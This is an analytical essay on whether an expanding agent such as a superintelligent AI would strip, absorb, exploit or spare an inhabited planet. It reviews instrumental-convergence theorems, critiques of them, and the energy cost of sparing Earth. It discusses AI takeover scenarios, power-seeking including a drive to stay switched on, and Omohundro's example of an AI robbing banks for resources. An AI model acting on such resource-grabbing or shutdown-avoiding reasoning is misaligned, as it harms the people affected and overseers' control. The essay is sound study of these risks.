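# Would an Expanding Intelligence Consume, Absorb or Spare Other Minds? The Cost-Benefit Arguments

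## The question and the options open to an expanding agent

An expansionist agent is one that keeps extending its control over matter, energy and space because having more of them helps it achieve its goals. It might be an artificial intelligence, a posthuman successor to a biological species, or an alien civilization that acts as a unit. Philosophers, computer scientists and futurists have argued for decades about what such an agent would do when it reached matter and energy that other minds already depend on. Most of them write about AI and humanity, but the choice has the same structure for any expanding agent and any minds in its way.

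One case will serve throughout. An agent is about to enclose a star much like the Sun in a Dyson swarm, which is a cloud of collectors that captures most of a star's light. A planet with 8 billion minds on it orbits the star. The inhabitants are about as capable as present-day humans, they need the starlight to live, and they can't stop the agent if it decides to go ahead. What does it do? (This is a question about prediction. What the agent ought to do is a separate matter, and the agent may not care about the answer.)

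### Four options

The agent can do one of four things with the minds on the planet:

1. Extraction. It takes the matter and energy that the minds consist of or depend on, without regard to whether they survive.
2. Absorption. It makes the minds, or what they know, part of itself, by copying, altering, running or merging them.
3. Continued use. It keeps the minds alive for what they produce, by exchange or by forced tribute.
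4. Sparing. It leaves the minds alive with enough resources to go on living, at some cost to itself.

The cost in the fourth definition matters because an agent that ignores a planet can still destroy the life on it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Nate Soares points out that if an AI wraps the Sun in a Dyson sphere, the biosphere freezes. This is extraction, and it requires no hostility or contact. To spare the planet, the agent has to leave a gap in the sphere, beam some light back, or give up the star, and each of these leaves it with less energy.

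Livestock illustrate the difference between continued use and sparing. Cows are in continued use, and Soares argues that humans keep them partly because nobody yet knows how to rearrange a cow's parts into something more useful. Horses lost most of their economic use when the automobile came, and their numbers fell dramatically. Some of the remaining horses still do useful work, but the rest are spared because some people like horses.

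An agent that taxes a people down to subsistence is using them rather than sparing them, even though it leaves them alive, because it collects everything they produce above their upkeep and comes out ahead. The test is whether the agent would cut off their light if they stopped producing, since an agent that was sparing them would not.

Suppose the agent scans all 8 billion brains and then dismantles the planet, people included. If it keeps the scans, this is absorption, even though it uses the atoms just as it would in extraction. Calling it absorption doesn't settle whether anybody survives, which is a dispute about personal identity. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store human brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he classes restoration by aliens as an exotic afterlife and still calls what comes before it death. He also doesn't count it as survival if an AI builds a facsimile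 of humanity optimized to its own taste. Building the facsimile from scans would be absorption with heavy alteration, while building it from scratch would be extraction followed by the creation of a new people.

A zoo is harder to classify. If the agent keeps the inhabitants on a reserve because some distant civilization would pay to have them alive, it is still sparing them, since they do no work and the agent gives up resources to maintain them. Confining them forever to one solar system at a low level of technology is also sparing, though an ungenerous form of it. Sparing ranges from keeping a bare reserve to having a flourishing neighbour, and an argument that the agent would spare the planet does not by itself establish where in that range the planet would end up.

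### Goals, intelligence and resources

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only as a means. Most people want money instrumentally and would lose interest in it if it couldn't buy anything. An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it has no final preference about what happens there or to the minds in it. The agent at the star could be indifferent to the planet and its people and still want the planet's matter instrumentally.

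The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent intelligent enough to enclose a star would not necessarily value other minds. His orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. A superintelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on one beach, or to calculate digits of pi. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so his thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts and fully understanding them would move anyone to act on them. An agent could be very good at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand those facts.

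The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom does not claim that all of them are equally easy to build or equally likely to occur. He also allows for exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to hold complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values as unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence already includes values. That seems right for an alien civilization, and Bostrom similarly said he would expect evolved aliens to have motives about food, injury and offspring, and perhaps about reputation if they are social. But an organism that values its own flourishing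 need not value anyone else's, and plenty of evolved creatures eat each other. The objection narrows the range of likely goals without showing that they include concern for strangers, so it gives less reason to expect the planet to be spared than it might appear to.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. One of them is a drive to acquire resources. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he named the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. He said that having more of these helps an agent achieve almost any goal, and that nothing in the goal makes the agent care who gets hurt along the way.

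Omohundro's standard example is a robot that wants only to win chess games. More computing power improves its play, and money buys books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expected such systems to use "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" to get resources that others already hold. Under the definitions above, trade and domination are continued use, theft and murder are extraction, and manipulation could serve either. His list includes neither absorption nor sparing.

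Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because people can have a reason to do something, such as fill out a tax return, without having a drive to do it. He restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He argued that even a superintelligence with no rivals to impress would have reason to keep acquiring resources after it had enough to run its own mind in comfort. Mature technology can turn generic matter and energy into almost anything, including faster thought, longer life, backups and defences, so there is nearly always a further use for more. Acquiring more also keeps getting easier. Once the agent can build a probe that copies itself, one successful launch opens up a large part of the observable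 universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest the rest, to build computers to plan the planet's affairs and defences to protect it.

Bostrom's argument assumes, in a parenthesis, that the territory is uninhabited. His estimate that a single probe is enough therefore applies to empty space, but the planet at the star is inhabited. He also grants that an agent unsure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic considerations nobody yet fully understands. His argument gives the agent a reason to want the planet's resources, but leaves open whether they are worth having when people live there.

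Philosophers have since questioned how strong a conclusion the convergence thesis supports. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reviewed the leading defences and concluded that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalized the thesis in decision theory and found at least some truth in it. But he found that it may have little predictive use, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing something about its final goals. He thought the thesis was more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

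An agent about to enclose a star, next to a planet that can't resist, is about as close to that as a case can get. The agent is also expansionist by assumption, so we don't need the thesis to explain why it reached the star. Thorstad's criticism does cast doubt on how often such agents would arise, and a reader who accepts it should treat everything that follows as conditional on one having arisen anyway.

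### The decision rule

A rational agent takes whichever option has the greatest value to it after costs. To compare them, set the zero point at an outcome in which the planet keeps what it needs and the agent gets nothing from it. Then write

- V for the value to the agent of the resources it would otherwise leave with the minds (the opportunity cost of sparing them);
- C for the cost of taking those resources, including effort, delay, damage and risk;
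- G for whatever the agent gains from leaving the minds as they are.

Extraction is worth V − C and sparing is worth G. So the agent spares the planet only if

G ≥ V − C.

If the planet's resources are worth 100 units to the agent and taking them would use up 30, the agent has reason to leave the people alone only if sparing them is worth at least 70 units to it. If taking the resources would use up more than 100 units, the agent would do better to leave them, even if it placed no value on sparing the people.

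The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because sparing must also beat the other two options. Absorption is worth roughly V − C, plus the value of what the agent gets from the minds, minus the resources needed to scan, store and run them. Continued use is worth what the minds provide, minus the resources needed to make them provide it. That last amount can change. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of a resource-using agent, which predicts that such agents will trade and cooperate only while doing so gains them more than taking the resources by force or other means. Bostrom makes the same point about his pi-calculating agent, which cooperates with humans until it expects to get more digits by destroying them.

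G can also be negative. Soares argues that a species which has just built one superintelligence might build another, so leaving it alone is risky. That risk is counted in G, so it should not be counted again in V or C.

The rule does not compare V with the agent's total wealth. The agent can harvest both the star and the planet, which answers the common objection that the planet is too small beside the star to bother with. Soares argues that the relevant comparison is between the energy in the biosphere and the energy needed to extract it, and that if the first is larger, an indifferent agent harvests the planet too. The planet's smallness can still favor sparing it, because when V is tiny, a tiny G is enough to outweigh it. A commenter under Soares's post replied that with so little at stake, even faint preferences about humanity, for or against, would dominate the decision. Both sides agree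 that the planet is worth little to the agent, but disagree about whether its reasons to spare the planet outweigh even that.

This framework is a way to organize the arguments, not a result. It requires each argument to be tied to a specific term and prevents the same consideration from being counted twice. For an agent that maximizes something, the inequality can't be false, and some value of G can always be chosen afterwards to fit whatever the agent does. The framework therefore yields no predictions until someone argues for the size of a term.

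### Three families of argument

Game-theoretic arguments treat the other minds as parties that can fight, trade, bargain or have friends. They mostly concern C and the returns from continued use. The general theory of why rational parties fight when a settlement would suit both comes mainly from the political scientist James Fearon, who set it out in 1995. For AI, Benson-Tilsen and Soares name two early optimists: Hall, who suggested in 2007 that powerful systems would behave ethically to gain from trade, and Waser, who argued in 2008 that cooperation is itself a convergent instrumental goal. Thermodynamic arguments are attempts to measure V by treating the planet as a stock of matter and energy. They have no single founder, but they draw on Freeman Dyson's 1960 proposal that an advanced civilization would surround its star with collectors, and on Rolf Landauer's 1961 work on the least energy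 needed to erase a bit of information. Posthuman arguments start from a world where minds run on computers and can be copied, edited and merged, which makes absorption a realistic option. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), in which minds that fail to earn their computing time shrink and disappear, or merge with others.

### What the case assumes

The agent is coherent, meaning it has stable preferences and acts to satisfy them. Omohundro argued that advanced systems would tend to become coherent. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in a circle, wasting time and fuel, and others can exploit the loop. Competition removes only the irrationalities that competitors currently exploit, but a system that can inspect and rewrite itself has reason to remove the rest too, where doing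 so takes few enough resources. Bostrom was less sure of this last step, since an agent that never expects to meet a clever exploiter loses little by keeping some incoherent beliefs. An agent with incoherent preferences might treat the planet better or worse than the rule implies, and we could not tell which from the rule.

The agent is also powerful enough to take the planet if it chooses. C is still not zero, because taking the planet would use energy and time, and third parties may be watching.

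Finally, known physics holds. Energy cannot be created from nothing, and nothing travels faster than light, so the agent's expansion has a maximum speed. Its range is also limited, because the universe is expanding and carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Resources are therefore finite, and the agent loses some of them by delaying. If it had an unlimited free source of energy, V would be close to zero, and it would have little reason to want the planet's share of the light.

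## Why an indifferent agent would take everything: the formal argument

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their mathematical model to make Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument about resources precise, and partly to answer people who thought a powerful agent would just ignore everybody else. In their model, an agent that is indifferent to a region leaves it alone only if the region holds nothing worth the resources needed to take it.

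### The model

The universe consists of n regions. At each time step, every region i is in some state sᵢ, and the agent picks one action for each region. That action and the region's current state determine its next state.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. The resources it allocates to a region determine what it can do there. An action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones, and any returned or new resources go into the pool. Resources include machines and techniques as well as energy and matter. The model can also represent space travel, since the agent can do nothing in a distant region until it has used the resources needed to get there. Regions affect each other only through the pool, so what the agent does to the planet affects what happens at the star only by changing the resources the agent has available.

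The agent's utility depends only on the final state of each region, and it is a sum:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent chooses the complete plan that maximizes the final U. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state the region could be in, so a living planet, a frozen planet and a cloud of solar collectors all count equally.

An action is *null* if it produces no new resources, though it can still change the region greatly. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that at every step returns at least the resources it used, and at some step produces new ones. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. A lunch is *compatible* with the agent's plan for the other regions if it uses only resources which that plan leaves idle or already assigns to this region.

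Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch", since the panels eventually produce as much energy as it took to make them. But their formal definition requires the resources used to be returned at every step, and a panel that takes a year to recover its energy doesn't meet that requirement. Treating construction and recovery as one long step avoids this problem, but the agent must then be able to spare the energy in the meantime.

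### Three theorems

**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and there is a cheap lunch in i that is compatible with some optimal plan. Then there is an optimal plan with a non-null action in i.

The agent loses nothing it values by taking from the region. A free lunch is compatible with every plan, so when one exists, the result holds whatever the agent wants elsewhere. But Theorem 1 shows only that taking from the region and leaving it alone are equally good by the agent's values.

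**Theorem 2.** Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without resources from region i. Suppose some plan b for those regions has U(b) > u, and a compatible cheap lunch c in region i supplies the resources b needs. Then, if the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal plan has a non-null action in i.

The proof combines b with c. Region i contributes the same constant k whatever happens to it, so the combined plan has total utility U(b) + k. Any plan with only null actions in i gets no resources from that region, so it has to rely on the other regions' own resources and can achieve at most u there. Its total is at most u + k, which is less than U(b) + k, so it is not optimal.

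**Theorem 3.** Let Δ be the difference in the agent's utility between the best and worst possible states of region i. If U(b) > u + Δ and the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold, then every optimal plan includes a non-null action in i, even though the agent is not indifferent to i.

Here Δ is the most the agent could lose from anything that happens in the region. Suppose the best possible state of the planet is worth 10 units more to the agent than the worst. The agent can get 100 units from the rest of the universe without the planet's resources and 115 with them. It gains 15 by taking them and loses at most 10, so it takes them.

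So a little concern for the inhabitants does not protect them. The agent must care about them more than it values what their resources could do elsewhere, and they may have no influence over that. In terms of the decision rule, U(b) − u corresponds to V − C, and Δ is the largest possible value of G if the agent's only reason to spare the planet is its preferences about it. When the gain is smaller than Δ, Theorem 3 doesn't apply. If the planet's resources would raise the total from 100 to 105 instead of 115, the agent might or might not take them, depending on its preferences about the planet.

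"Every optimal plan has a non-null action in i" is also a much weaker conclusion than "the agent takes everything". The agent could satisfy it by taking a scoop of sand or by buying something. To conclude that the agent takes the whole planet, we have to keep applying the theorem to what is left, and each application requires another cheap lunch and some use for the proceeds.

### The Bit Universe

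Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy case, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. A bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for useless, disordered matter. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. The agent can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants 1s, and it gives the 1s in each region a weight of zero or more.

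This example has two regions of four bits each. The inhabited region starts as 1100, which is how its inhabitants like it, and the outside region starts as 0000. To the agent, each 1 is worth 1 in the outside region and w in the inhabited region.

At w = 0 the agent is indifferent to the inhabited region. If it left the region alone, it would burn two outside bits to get the energy to flip the other two, for a utility of 2. It burns the four inhabited bits instead, because that gives it enough energy to flip all four outside bits, for a utility of 4.

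At w = 0.25 the agent places a small value on the inhabitants' two 1s. It could spare them by burning the two inhabited 0s and one outside bit for three units of energy, then flipping the remaining three outside bits, for a total of 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. But burning all four inhabited bits gives it 4, so it burns them all.

At w = 2, the agent prefers 1s in the inhabited region to 1s outside. It burns three outside bits, uses two of the resulting units to turn 1100 into 1111, and uses the third to set the last outside bit to 1. The utility is 4 × 2 + 1 = 9.

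| Weight w | Inhabited region ends as | 1s outside | Utility | Best utility with 1100 left as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | XXXX | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 11XX | 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1 | 9 | 6 |

The agent changes 1100 at every weight, because it would always rather have 1s in place of the two 0s, or else the energy.

Theorem 3 explains only part of the table. Here u is 2, U(b) is 4 and Δ is 4w, so the theorem applies when 4 > 2 + 4w, or w < 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the agent keeps the inhabitants' 1s and burns their 0s. Above 1, it stops drawing energy from the region and sends energy in. Flipping a bit uses energy and produces none, so the rewriting at w = 2 consists entirely of null actions, and none of the three theorems covers it. The rewriting results from the utility function that Benson-Tilsen and Soares chose for the example.

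Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent interferes with the inhabited region whatever its values are. But if the region had started as 1111, an agent with w above 0.5 would not have touched it, because the region would already have been in the state the agent liked best. The inhabitants are safe if they want exactly what the agent wants for them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that is unlikely for humans, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, while the agent pushes the world toward an extreme. An agent that valued planets for their forests might leave the forests standing and replace the cities.

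### Why "there is more energy elsewhere" doesn't help

The physicist Frank Tipler asserted in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. In the model, abundance elsewhere is not enough to make an agent do so. In Theorem 2, u already includes everything the agent can get elsewhere, so making the rest of the universe richer raises both sides of the comparison.

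If the Bit Universe had 4,000 outside 0s instead of four, an agent with w = 0 that left the inhabited region alone would end up with 2,000 outside 1s, and one that burned the four inhabited bits would end up with 2,002. The agent would burn them for the extra two. Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that it may be easier to cool computers in space and to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt, but an indifferent agent can do those things and also strip the biosphere, and it will do so whenever stripping it yields more resources than it uses.

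Abundance could still matter in two ways. First, the agent might run out of uses for energy. If every outside bit were already a 1, the agent would have no use for the energy from the inhabited region, and Theorem 2 would not apply. Tipler's argument therefore requires that the agent have no use for more energy, which having a lot of it does not guarantee.

That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a superintelligent theorem prover whose only goal is to settle one conjecture. It might still turn the Earth into computers, because every additional resource makes success slightly more probable. The increase could be tiny and still be reason enough for an indifferent agent, as long as it outweighs what the agent would lose by taking the resources.

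The other is that the agent's machines might all gain more resources elsewhere. Sending them to the planet is then not a compatible lunch, and the inhabitants are spared until the richer places run out. In the model this is only a delay. The agent's plan can be any length and only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by waiting.

### Testing the premises

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a summary by a computer science student, described the thesis as proven within a reasonable toy model. A commenter objected that instrumental convergence can't be proven because it is not a mathematical fact. In the commenter's view, people can build toy models in which it happens, but they then have to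 ask how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how relevant the model is to reality. The commenter expected the result to hold across a wide class of toy models, and the student agreed to edit the post.

The additive utility function rules out any preference about how regions relate to each other, such as a wish that minds unlike the agent exist somewhere in the universe. It also rules out any preference about how things come about, so the model cannot represent an agent that would rather not kill anyone, as opposed to one that prefers final states with more people in them. In the model, dismantling the planet, using the matter for a million years and putting everything back at the end is equivalent to never having touched it.

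The agent also knows everything it needs to know and finds the best plan every time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that no real system could do this, but they argue that a system which approximates a maximizer would very likely strip the same regions if it could work out how. They compare it to a strong chess program, which you can predict will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. That is reasonable for an agent able to enclose a star, and less so for a weaker one. Even for the stronger agent, the assumption rules out curiosity as a reason to keep the inhabitants, because an agent that already knows everything has nothing to learn from them.

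The model treats a region's inhabitants only as part of how the region responds to the agent's actions. They can make the agent use more resources to take their planet, but they can't strike at its other regions or call on allies there, because regions affect each other only through the agent's pool of resources. The agent is outside the physical world and can't be harmed unless someone adds a special rule to allow it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the model handles other agents only if the first agent has some general method for predicting what they will do.

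*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) relaxes this a little by requiring an AI to use resources to gain the power to take from others. Reaching power level s requires c(s) resources, which rises faster as s grows, and an AI with power s can take everything held by weaker agents. If each increase in power always brings in more resources than it uses, the AI gains as much power as it can. Otherwise it may do better to stop sooner, and anyone stronger than its stopping point keeps what they have. The AI also has to take from the weak before it has enough resources to take from the strong. The planet at the star is weak, so this version gives no reason to expect the AI to spare it.

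Finally, Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason that resources are never detrimental, since having more of them only increases the agent's freedom of action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states exactly when this is true. Let Π₁ be the set of policies open to an agent and Π₂ a larger set that contains all of them. Then

best value attainable in Π₂ ≥ best value attainable in Π₁,

provided that the environment, the objective and the history so far are the same in both cases, and that the old options keep their value and cost nothing extra to retain. This holds for *having* more options. *Acquiring* them takes time, changes the environment and may provoke other agents, and all of that has to go into the calculation. The definition of a cheap lunch deals with part of the problem, because every step must return the resources it used. The part it misses is time, since delay is free in the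 model.

### Thorstad's critique

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds it plausible, but not new, that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat humanity badly. He illustrates the point with coffee beans, which he cares little for and grinds up every morning.

Thorstad denies that the theorems tell us much about agents in general. To conclude that AI will permanently disempower humanity, one must show that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, not just that power would be useful to them. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

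Theorem 3 does cover agents with other concerns, so his reply to it is about how much the agent would take. He grants that a powerful agent will probably sometimes find it best to move resources out of the region where humans live, and notes that most actors should sometimes make such transfers. But he denies that Benson-Tilsen and Soares have shown that it would take enough to disempower humanity. This seems right, because Theorem 3 applies only if the gain elsewhere exceeds Δ, and nothing in the theorem gives a reason to think that it does.

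He adds that philosophers have worked for decades on ways to block objectionable trade-offs, including moral constraints, priority for the worst off, aversion to risk, and utility functions with an upper bound. A designer could also tell the agent to multiply the value of each act by the probability that humans would judge it not to be catastrophic. In the Bit Universe at w = 0, burning the inhabited region is worth 4 and leaving it alone is worth 2. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that humans would judge the burning not to be catastrophic, and is certain they would say the same of leaving the region alone, the scores become 0.4 and 2, so the inhabitants keep their bits.

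And why should w be low in the first place? Thorstad points out that the model does not explain where the weights come from. Presumably designers set them, and it would be a "simple matter" to set the human region's weight high, after which resources would flow into it. (His Bit Universe differs from the original, in that only 1s can burn and utility accumulates over time, but the criticism works for both.)

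Benson-Tilsen and Soares are closer to Thorstad here than they seem. They do not claim that powerful AI must be dangerous, and they recommend either not building maximizers or giving them the right incentives about regions where people live. They disagree with Thorstad about how hard this is, and the row for w = 2 counts against him. The weight there is high and resources do flow in, but the inhabitants wanted 1100 and got 1111. Specifying what the weight multiplies is harder than choosing a large weight.

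Several of his replies also depend on a designer who wants the planet spared. If an alien civilization arrives at the star, nobody will have chosen w with the inhabitants in mind. An upper bound on utility doesn't require such a designer, but it helps only if the agent cares somewhat about the planet, because an indifferent agent will take the resources for any net gain.

Thorstad's 2026 paper mentions Benson-Tilsen and Soares only in a footnote and concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They count the ways an agent's rewards could be shuffled among the possible states of the world, and find that most favor staying switched on, because being switched off is a single state with no further options. Thorstad objects that we can learn little from this about any actual agent. Most shuffles of his own values would have him harm an old lady rather than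 help her across the street, but there is no real chance that he will harm her.

He also imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem favors going there. So either telling powerful agents about Dreamland would make them safe, or counting states is not a good guide to what they would do.

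This objection doesn't affect the regional model, which assumes indifference without counting possible goals. It does weaken one common reason for expecting indifference, that there are far more ways of not caring about humans than of caring about them. Thorstad thinks AI systems can learn better values than a random draw would give them. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give every human tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A chat reply is weak evidence about what a far more powerful agent would do at a star. Still, he is right that anyone who argues from indifference needs to explain why the agent would be indifferent.

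### Do agents pursue power by default?

Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to study agents whose goals we don't know, treating their desires as selected at random. As Thorstad reports it, Gallow found that such agents tend to preserve their options and current desires and to leave less of the future to chance, but have few other tendencies in common. Gallow adds that disempowering humans might even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

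Tarsney is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis, but he thinks the regional model gives it only limited support, because the model depends on so many assumptions about how regions and resources work. His own framework does not use those assumptions. In it, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events toward one of a finite set of outcomes. Its power at any point is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it could still bring about. A "random agent" maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that favors no outcome over any other.

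Tarsney proves that if one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it than the other. If the better position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept a small enough risk to reach it. Energy, money and computing power plausibly extend the range in this way, though Tarsney warns that this claim involves quite a bit of idealization.

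He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power will predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is satisfied with any outcome but one prefers A, where it is certain to succeed, to B, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers B, where its chance is 1/2 rather than 1/3. We can't say which position gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so this limit matters a lot.

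An agent's goals make the least difference to the appeal of power when that power is nearly absolute. An agent able to bring about any outcome with certainty is in the best possible position, whatever it wants, and coming close is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects most agents to find such power tempting, unless they already have excellent prospects without it or the downsides of seeking it are very large. Convergence may be little help in predicting how agents behave in a crowded world, where even the strongest can't hope for near-absolute power.

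Tarsney does not claim that gaining power always means taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Power is harder to share among agents that want different things and won't defer to each other, and Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power for oneself means disempowering others. The answer is clearer for matter and starlight, since light that the agent's collectors absorb does not reach the planet.

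### Is the lunch cheap?

All three theorems assume that a "cheap lunch" is available. There would be none if collecting the planet's energy took more energy than it yielded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director, included this condition when it announced the result in *New paper*. According to the announcement, agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are useful enough to outweigh what it takes to extract them.

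Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that the Earth would fail this test. They cite estimates of the sunlight and the chemical energy in biomass available per square meter of land, but they don't estimate the resources an agent would use to collect that energy. They also note that humans have readily gained a surplus from the biosphere, but humans already lived there. The agent at the star would have to send machinery to the planet or divert light that the planet now receives, and it could have used that machinery elsewhere.

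## What it costs to leave an inhabited planet alone

The biggest loss from sparing the planet comes from any delay it causes, but a year's delay reduces what the agent could eventually reach by less than a billionth. The figures below are for the Sun and the Earth, and they would be similar for any planet warmed by a Sun-like star.

### Light, food and rock

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius R at distance d. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere of area 4πd², so the share that hits the Earth is

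πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

The Earth has a radius of 6.4 million meters and orbits 150 billion meters from the Sun, so it intercepts 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷.

The people themselves need much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. The essay *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* uses the same figures, but its percentage for the Earth's share of sunlight is 100 times too large. The 800 gigawatts is the energy in their food, which takes more energy to grow. If crops turn 1% of the light they receive into food, the people need 80 terawatts of sunlight, which is still only 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output.

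Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected an indifferent agent to strip the biosphere as well. If life on land stores 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square meter, burning all of it, across about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square meters, would yield 1.5 × 10²² joules. The Sun emits that much in 40 microseconds, so an agent would lose more energy if its swarm started work a millisecond late than if it left that life unburned.

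An agent that can turn matter into energy could get far more from the planet's rock than from the sunlight that falls on it. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) counts planets as material for storing and processing information, which an advanced civilization could also convert into energy if necessary. The Earth's mass is 5.9 × 10²⁴ kilograms. By E = mc², that equals 5.3 × 10⁴¹ joules, or 44 million years of the Sun's output. This is about ten million times the energy of all the sunlight that falls on the Earth over the Sun's ten-billion-year life. The familiar figure of one part in 2.2 billion, which is the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth, therefore understates what a very advanced agent would give up by leaving the planet intact. The Earth is still a small part of the Solar System's matter, with about three millionths of the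 Sun's mass.

### Living beside a Dyson swarm

The agent does not need the inhabited planet to build its swarm of solar collectors. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how machines could build one from Mercury alone. The machines would turn half of Mercury into thin mirrors that orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun and focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. They would start with one square kilometer of solar panels and use the power from each batch of collectors to mine material for the next. The swarm would grow exponentially, and the machines would finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years.

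A swarm at that distance lies between the Earth and the Sun. If the agent wants sunlight to get through, it has to keep open a gap that follows the Earth around its orbit. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* points out that this is awkward, because anything closer to the Sun orbits faster than the Earth. Collectors at Mercury's distance go around in 88 days, so each one near the plane of the Earth's orbit would pass between the Earth and the Sun about every 116 days, and would have to fold up or move aside each time.

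The gap also has to be wide, because sunlight comes from the Sun's whole disc. For everyone on the daylit side of the Earth to see all of that disc, the gap must be about 860,000 kilometers across, which is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the area of the sphere on which the collectors orbit. The agent would lose about 30,000 times as much light through this gap as the Earth receives, unless it put a second set of collectors farther out to catch the light that misses the Earth. It could instead close the gap and use mirrors to send the Earth only the light it needs. To lose only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, the agent must do one of these things well.

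Waste heat is the other difficulty. The swarm has to get rid of nearly all the energy it collects, and it does so as infrared radiation. If it radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now receives in sunlight, so a planet that also had a gap would get roughly double. The essay warns that the infrared would cook the Earth unless the agent aimed it carefully. (This also complicates Soares's picture of a freezing biosphere. A planet outside a complete swarm might stay warm, but it would be dark, and the plants would die anyway.)

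### What a delay costs

Delay costs the agent galaxies, because the accelerating expansion of the universe keeps shrinking its *reachable universe*, the set of galaxies it could still get to. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the radius of this region at 16.5 billion light-years for anything travelling at the speed of light, and calculates that it shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share lost in a year is about

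3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

This amounts to about 3 galaxies a year out of 20 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. The proportion is much the same for slower probes, down to about 2% of the speed of light.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
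| 1 billion years | 20% |

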